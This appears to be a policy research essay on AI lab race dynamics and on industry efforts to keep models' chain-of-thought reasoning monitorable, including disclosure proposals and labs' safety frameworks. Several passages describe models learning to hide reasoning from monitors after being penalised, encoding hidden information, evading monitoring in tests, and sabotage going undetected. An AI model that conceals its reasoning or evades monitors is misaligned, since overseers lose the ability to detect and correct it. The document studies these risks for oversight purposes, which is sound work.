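The three researchers, then all at OpenAI, drew five conditions for cooperation from this inequality. Labs need to trust one another highly (a high *p*), gain a lot if they all cooperate (a high *a*), not lose too much if a rival lets them down (a *b* that is not too low), gain little by cheating (a low *c*) and all lose a lot if everyone cheats (a low *d*).

In the assurance game above, the four payoffs happen to matter equally. If any one of them shifts half a point in favor of cooperation, the confidence a lab needs falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The four rivals who were not quite reliable enough would then be more than reliable enough. An advocate of cooperation could therefore work on whichever payoff is easiest to change. Insuring careful labs against lost business would help as much as fining careless labs more heavily.

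In most industries, outside forces have already changed these payoffs. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers have prevented a general race to the bottom on drug safety by making unsafe products expensive for their makers. They expected those forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and many victims of an accident would not be customers. They also compare two attempts at self-regulation, noting that the American nuclear operators' inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose real sanctions.

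Trust and distrust between labs both tend to reinforce themselves, since a lab that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less in return. Askell and colleagues thought single-round games make the outlook for cooperation seem too bleak, because real labs interact repeatedly and can build trust early. But they added that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round.

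They also conceded that the division into cooperating and defecting is too simple. A company can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and a vague agreement leaves rivals unsure whether anyone has broken it. Both problems apply to monitorability because it can erode in small steps.

### More teams and more knowledge

A lab can usually give up some safety for speed without giving up all of it, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success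 at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

Consider first the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The two balance at:

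s = μ/(e·n), or complete safety if that figure is above 1

Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it loses less by being reckless, while the benefit of moving up in the race stays the same. Enmity between teams also reduces safety because it makes losing worse. A high μ increases safety because skill then decides most of the race and cutting corners gains little.

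Knowledge makes matters worse. A team that knows it is weak also knows that cutting corners is its best hope. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting safety to catch up. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Setting μ at 2 and e at 1 in the model's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

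| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Armstrong and colleagues found two exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. Full public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low.

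These results come from a contest in which each team chooses only once. Teams therefore can't reward a rival's restraint or punish its absence, and can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much risk to take to win. Models in which firms move repeatedly lead to a different conclusion about openness.

### Models in which labs can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

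Whether the firms race or pace depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If a particular average of the hazard of racing is below 0.5, the firms race and no promise to pace can last. Above 1, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between those values, both racing and pacing are self-sustaining, as in an assurance game.

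In the middle range, a small gain can be enough to keep a race going. In one worked example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival races on, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%, and both firms would be better off if both slowed down. The leader still races because it does not expect the rival to slow down after catching up.

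Pacing lasts in this model if the firms threaten to race forever after any breach and joint pacing is worth more to them than joint racing. Hidden progress weakens the threat because a firm that speeds up in secret keeps its lead after its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh derive the longest detection delay that a truce can survive. With the same profits and safety rate and a discount rate of 3, their formula allows a delay about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. A truce is therefore most sensitive to secrecy when the danger seems moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside a lab, could shorten the delay by revealing progress before a model's release.

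Greater openness does not always help firms stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can never restart once they stop, then add doubt about whether a rival is rational enough ever to stop. Both firms race until disaster if trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to do so if trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first prevent an early halt, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping becomes self-sustaining again only when detection is faster still.

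Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about promises. Gan models three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' own joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not evidence about real labs.

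In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Of the racing lab's 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from competition for the commercial prize. The 7.5 is partly built in, because Gan set the strength of that competition to make the model reproduce the assumed race. Two labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance.

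In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down collapses because every lab would gain by speeding up again. But each lab in the model picks one level of research effort and sticks to it, so rivals cannot retaliate. Gan's model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* differ largely on whether labs can see a breach and respond before the defector's lead becomes decisive.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Above a critical market size, the firms in the paper's model race to build it even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

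These models all assume calculating players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested people in the same position. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

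Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the previous round. They behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind predicted unsafe choices is weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, and no player could cause a disaster for both sides. Still, the experiment suggests that defection can spread even when nothing in the rules compels anyone to follow.

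### Is it really a race?

Arguments for moving fast often rest on what other developers would do. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* recounts an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked whether people who want AI to slow down want to lose an arms race. The objection is that slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the race the same way in its title.

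*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason danger might not deter anyone. If a disaster would hurt a player equally whoever caused it, it doesn't affect the player's choice between moving first and moving second, so only the prize matters. This reasoning holds for a lab whose rival will go ahead in any case, but not for a lab whose rival would stop if the lab stopped, because mutual restraint avoids the disaster.

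*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, builds on that difference. Suppose everyone gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A player who builds it alone gains W if it is aligned and loses D if it is not, and the chance of misalignment is q. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which removes a common argument for racing.

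Readers of the essay objected to how it weighs winning against avoiding disaster. Someone who cares about the far future might value the two equally. A leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry, since with a delay they could die before the cure arrives. The essay also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If a latecomer's misaligned system could also cause a disaster, the case for holding back is stronger.

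Others doubt that first place is worth much. Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, argued in Time that an ordinary arms race can have a human winner, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI itself. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the companies to chess champions, whose aggressive play does not prove that winning is good for them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of two countries that can be used to estimate how large the winner's advantage must be to justify racing. It assumes that racing leaves an 85% chance of a safe outcome. If a safe win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a safe second place 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, then two equal rivals who both hold back can each expect 1 − W/2. A country that races can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to come first, so racing cannot be better than mutual restraint unless W is above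 0.3.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) similarly argue that, for states, the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence imply a "trust dilemma" in which cooperation is the better strategy. *To regulate or not* (2019) is more guarded, finding that individual and common interests conflict only under specific conditions and that much depends on how long the race is likely to last.

The critics are right that a high enough risk of shared disaster turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Their argument applies less to readable reasoning or pre-release tests, where a single lapse is unlikely to end the world and ordinary commercial payoffs still dominate. Even an assurance game doesn't guarantee cooperation, as the example of the four 90% reliable rivals showed.

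Labs that agree on the stakes may still have different incentives if they disagree about the risk. Suppose two labs agree that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will build no matter what its rival does. The second would hold back if the first did, but not alone, so once it understands what the first believes, it races too.

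## What have labs agreed about keeping models' reasoning readable?

No public agreement obliges any frontier lab to keep its models' reasoning readable. Some of the labs' researchers signed a position paper on the subject in July 2025, the labs' industry body published a short list of norms six months later, and individual companies have described their own practices. All of these rely on labs to report their own lapses, as two labs did in 2026.

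### The 2025 position paper

Forty-one people signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Most of the others came from the UK's AI Security Institute or from safety research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Senior signatories included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese lab signed. According to a notice on the first page, the paper gives the views of individuals and not necessarily those of their employers, so their signatures did not commit any company.

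The signatories wanted developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Each request leaves the decision with the developer, so a lab could follow all of them and still release a model that nobody can monitor. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a lab "might prefer" to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. If a lab is considering an architecture without readable reasoning, it might think about whether to proceed and record its decision in the system card.

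Some of this looseness was deliberate. Korbak and colleagues thought that grading a model's reasoning might improve its alignment a good deal, and that a firm promise never to do so could rule out that benefit.

Kokotajlo, who had signed the paper, welcomed it although it committed nobody to anything. He hoped that common knowledge of the danger would prevent labs from abandoning readable reasoning, or at least delay them. Such knowledge has some value in an assurance game, because each lab can assume that its rivals understand the danger and know that it does too. But a lab still wouldn't know whether its rivals would give anything up to avoid the danger.

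Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, was more doubtful. Commenting on the online announcement by Korbak and colleagues, he recalled that safety researchers had until recently favoured the opposite practice. They wanted labs to reward models for each reasoning step that people approved of, expecting this to make the models easier to understand. Anthropic had once suggested that using only this method might be the simplest way to deal with many problems. Then rewarding only the final result proved more effective, and labs adopted it. Hilton expected labs to abandon a rule against training on chains of thought about as quickly once breaking it became useful, and he praised the paper for not proposing one.

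Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that there had hardly been a consensus to break. He remembered perhaps five to ten people at his company, out of thousands, who preferred step-by-step rewards for safety reasons. Kokotajlo remembered it the same way, and he thought the consensus on monitorability was already broader than the earlier one. These recollections weaken Hilton's precedent, but they don't rebut his prediction, which Shah roughly agreed with.

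### The Frontier Model Forum's norms

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned most of the paper's requests into recommended norms for the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It recommends that developers:

- create tests of monitorability and, once standard tests exist, report the results in model cards "as appropriate";
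- all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice";
- all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other tools give as much insight into a model;
- treat monitorability as a key safety feature, and use the scores to guide choices of algorithms, data and architecture.

Taken literally, "all else equal" covers only a choice between two otherwise identical designs. A lab tempted by latent reasoning never faces that choice, because it wants the new design for being cheaper or more capable. On a looser reading, the Forum wants labs to weigh lost monitorability against a design's benefits, and it does call this loss a significant drawback of latent reasoning. But it doesn't say how large a benefit would justify the loss. One lab could refuse a design that would cut its running costs by a fifth, another could adopt it, and both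 could claim to have followed the norm. The Forum also accepts that other considerations may override its advice and, like Korbak and colleagues, gives step-by-step grading as an example.

The advice against making reasoning look nice addresses a danger that comes partly from labs' fear for their reputations. In a scenario Kokotajlo had described, a company sees its model thinking about cheating, penalises it for writing such things, and finds that bad behaviour in deployment goes down. Commercial and public-relations pressures both favour doing this, despite the concealment that Baker's team observed. For a similar reason, the Forum does not recommend publishing raw chains of thought, since a lab whose customers could read everything would want to tidy it up. Without publication, the public cannot check the reasoning for itself.

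### What each lab promises on its own

OpenAI uses the strongest language. In a document published the day it released Astra, OpenAI called preserving chain-of-thought monitorability "a core goal of the research program" and also reported that monitorability had declined.

OpenAI had done much of what the 2025 paper called for. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests, and the company ran such tests on Astra and published unflattering results. It still released the model, pointing out that most of the bad results came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. So OpenAI treats monitorability as a research goal and may sell a model that falls short of it.

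Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that its practice is not to train against monitors that read chains of thought or a model's internal activity. One of the two exceptions it reported was an accident, and the other was a set of training examples, based on earlier models' transcripts, that it had filtered using the reasoning text. Anthropic also claims less for readable reasoning than OpenAI does. It has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its thinking, and relies on the narrower claim that long reasoning about a subject should show up in the text.

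Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions a significant investment in monitoring chains of thought, but the company's safety team expects that if monitorability is lost, it will probably rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is untrustworthy. Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan have since argued that commitments by developers, or possibly regulation, should preserve transparent architectures. Under their proposal, a developer that moved away from chains of thought would have to show that monitorability had not suffered.

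Meta's only connections to these efforts are one researcher's signature on the 2025 paper and its membership of the Forum. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had no signatory on the paper, were not among the Forum's six early members, and appear to have made no public promise of their own about keeping reasoning readable. The statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't specify a level of monitorability below which the company would hold a model back, and none depends on what a rival does. They therefore fall short of a truce, although each lab can see that the other two share its concern.

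### What the labs disclose

The July 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* was based on the idea that labs might trust one another more if each published comparable measurements. It proposed outside access to models' reasoning and four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. After Astra's release, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Jacob Davies, who did the work on the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge, revised the proposal. They made outside access a separate indicator and added details of the model's architecture to the proposed disclosures, since a model can keep writing a chain of thought after it no longer needs one. They also repeated the audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using what the three had published by mid-October.

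| Indicator | What a developer would provide | All three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access and architecture | Raw chains of thought for qualified outsiders, and design details they can check | Partial |
| Naturalness | A score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the model's real reasoning | Partial |
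| Detection | The share of harmful acts that get past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone | Full |

Testing faithfulness requires several methods because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. Planted hints, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, reveal only justifications added after the answer. A model may also need the extra computation that comes with writing even though the words mean little, so researchers alter the text and see whether performance drops. The exact wording may also encode hidden information, which researchers test for by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. Anthropic tried this on Mythos Preview's mathematics, and the model did just as well with the paraphrase. No leading developer reports the full set of tests, and Google DeepMind does not routinely include any in its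 safety reports.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* presents the audit as evidence that full reporting is feasible, because at least one lab has reported each indicator. That reading is generous, since no lab earned more than partial marks on four of the five indicators. Even on uplift, where full marks were given, the labs can't be ranked because they use different tasks, conditions and metrics. No standard test is available, so the Forum's condition for regular reporting has arguably not yet been met, and a lab can decline to publish a given score without breaking the norm.

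Davies and Bearman also mostly chose indicators that measure how monitorable a finished model is. They left out what happened in training because outsiders often can't verify it and labs treat it as a trade secret. That is sensible for a disclosure scheme, but it omits the stage where a lab would breach the Forum's advice against training the chain of thought. Outsiders normally learn of such a breach only if the lab finds it and admits it.

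### Training on reasoning by mistake

In Anthropic's accident, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to Mythos Preview's chains of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases, the reasoning was exposed to a preference model, which scores text according to what people are likely to approve of. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning much, but thinks it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

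Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other such cases. Claude Opus 4's training had earlier exposed its reasoning too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, near the end of training.

Redwood thought that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the largest error, if the checker knew to look for it. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, the same check would have missed it about 99 times in 100, and a 95% chance of finding a faulty sample would have required checking about 30,000. An automated check could go further by changing only the chain of thought in many samples and testing whether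 the reward changed. Redwood guessed that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It added that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, so these lapses might not be typical of the company's safety work.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect training on chains of thought, run it over past training, and found that some automated graders had been reading the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI's main corrective measure is the detection system, which should catch any repeat.

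OpenAI also investigated the mistake's effects and concluded that they were unlikely to be substantial. Graders with access to the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders without it, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly steady through the affected training. The company repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

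Redwood Research, which saw a draft before publication, mostly agreed. It thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the news would otherwise have caused. But it also described a case the evidence could not rule out, in which the model mentions a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts (15 in every million attempts overall) and the grader marks it down only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. Whether so little pressure would be enough depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total, which OpenAI keeps secret. Its reviewer found the post very reasonable if one gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that the company picked its evidence to reassure readers.

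These cases show how little outsiders can check. Redwood's researchers, who follow the subject closely and had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to protect the chain of thought, still praised the company for something it had not achieved. There is no sign that either lab graded reasoning on purpose, but outsiders would see much the same thing if a lab did so and later called it a bug.

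Assigning blame is also awkward. OpenAI found its error because it checked, and Anthropic published an embarrassing number that nobody could have forced it to disclose. If customers and critics punish labs that disclose mistakes, other labs have less reason to look for their own. A competitor that reports nothing may have made no such mistake, never checked, or decided not to tell anyone.

Even perfect compliance might not keep models' reasoning readable. Labs train new models partly on text from older ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that its line of models goes back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood's review suggests that training on older models' text, and habits that spread from a model's answers to its reasoning, could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

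### Making the norm checkable

A norm needs more enforcement when labs give up more by following it. Delaney and colleagues, also at IAPS, describe voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements as ways to keep reasoning readable, and tie the choice among them to the size of the monitorability tax relative to the public benefit. In the previous section's game, a lab gained 2 points by dropping a safeguard alone, and an expected penalty of 2.5 for looking reckless was enough to deter a lab that trusted its rival. If a new architecture raised the gain to 3, that penalty would no longer be enough, and a government would have to add to it, for example with a fine. International agreements are an option because a domestic rule would still leave developers in other countries free to switch to the new architecture.

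Nobody knows how large the tax will become, so Delaney and colleagues also recommend steps that make sense whatever its size. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results. Governments should build the means of verification before they need them, and outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures in case current ones fall out of use.

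A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described how verification could work. Its main measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without writing down a readable step. Labs would report this for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator would confirm the figures but would not have to see the architecture, because interviews with staff and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. Pachocki gave roughly this kind of figure when he said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the public had only his word for it.

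Labs would still have to decide what to promise. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic suggested a joint commitment based on results. Labs would use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected by a monitor, even after testers had tried hard to bring out its best performance. The monitor could use any tool that the lab uses in practice, so a lab that had learned to read latent reasoning could adopt it. Hubinger thought a joint statement might be a realistic start.

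A reply in the same exchange argued for a promise about architecture as well. It reasoned that by the time a finished model fails a test, many people have put months of work into it and want to ship it, so they will dispute the test or patch the model with a little extra training instead of starting again. Astra gives this worry some support, since OpenAI measured the decline before launch and launched anyway. Hubinger's side of the argument is that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it. But that evidence could take several generations of models to appear, because a new architecture might make no immediate difference to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and only speed up the gains from one generation to the next. By then, a lab might have built too much around the design to give it up.

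## Have labs kept their safety promises when a rival moved ahead?

The labs' statements about keeping models' reasoning readable are too vague for anyone to show that a lab broke one. Safety frameworks are more specific, but several let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival is less careful, so doing so sometimes breaks no promise. Since 2024, labs have rewritten commitments, published safety reports late and cut testing short, and in some of these cases people inside the companies cited competition as a reason. It is harder to find a lab that dropped a particular safeguard because a particular rival had dropped it first.

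### What the frameworks allow if a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". If another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to weaken its own in the same area, which the company's summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, words as "we may adjust our requirements."

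OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, then judge that changing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Suppose safeguards against biological misuse could be scored out of 10. OpenAI's score 8, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards score 3. OpenAI could lower its own to 4 if the overall risk stayed about the same. The weaker the rival's safeguards are, the easier that condition is to meet, because an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains little from a weaker OpenAI one. The only firm requirement left is then that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, so the minimum depends on the rival.

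*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk without specifying how much assurance is enough. Since real safeguards don't come with scores either, an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had kept its protections above a competitor's.

OpenAI's safety advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgement, so in principle the group could accept weaker protections partly because of a rival's release, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

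Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and quoted Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk non-profit. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked the clause since. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, and in August Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version. The rating did bring stronger safeguards for the release, so the framework had some effect.

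In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures for the industry as a whole, arguing that they do society much less good if only one company takes them. It wrote that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. In its framework of the same month, Meta reserved the highest level of risk for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model that only matched what people could already get elsewhere was less likely to qualify, so a competitor's release could reduce Meta's obligations without a special clause about rivals.

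### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known promise by a lab to restrain itself unilaterally. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. A revision in October 2024 made the testing rules more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

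On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic unilaterally promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters on dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review that report in some circumstances. It has also set safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

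The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding. Under them, a developer of AI that could automate AI research should make a strong case that neither outsiders, nor its own staff up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security that could stop even well-funded attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, though it did give up a promise about future models.

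An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that passes the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
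| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor has a highly capable model or will soon have one | No commitment to delay |

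The last row does not appear in the appendix but is inferred from what the other three rows leave out. It describes the situation in which a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most. The company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies continuing mainly because its own models add little to that risk. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must explicitly approve the report. OpenAI's clause has no such approval rule, but it requires OpenAI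 to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's stated reason was that one careful lab could not make the industry safe. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company as citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

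In the policy, Anthropic describes a world in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, and writes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. So the company weakened its promise because it expected rivals to defect and competition had already become intense, but it did not point to a specific safeguard that another lab had dropped.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly.

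A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on whether every other company adopted one. The employees had talked about revising it as they learned more, which the critic considered drastically different. The critic argued that if the commitment had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

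The new text gives the critic some support, because Anthropic writes in it that the previous policy required the company to reduce its models' risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." Karnofsky's account is compatible with this, since a company can make an unconditional commitment and still keep the power to change it. But a commitment the company can change is much less useful to a rival or a regulator who needs to know what the company will do under pressure. Anthropic did at least make the change openly, with a public record of the differences.

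Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. The argument continued into October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the policy rewrite in a list of nine complaints about the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei responded by defending the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed other choices that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, such as strong biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's AI safety law.

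Not every change to the policy had to do with rivals. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. In May 2025, about a week before it activated its third level of security with Claude Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to withstand. It said the threats in question did not call for such protection. Nothing in the policy's record of revisions suggests that competition caused either change, although the dates alone might. Some later revisions strengthened oversight, including one in April 2026 that let the Trust demand an outside review.

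The commitments in the appendix may soon matter in practice. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and that a day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might already have crossed it in July. Once Anthropic has a highly capable model, what it has committed to do depends on how close its competitors are and how careful they are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

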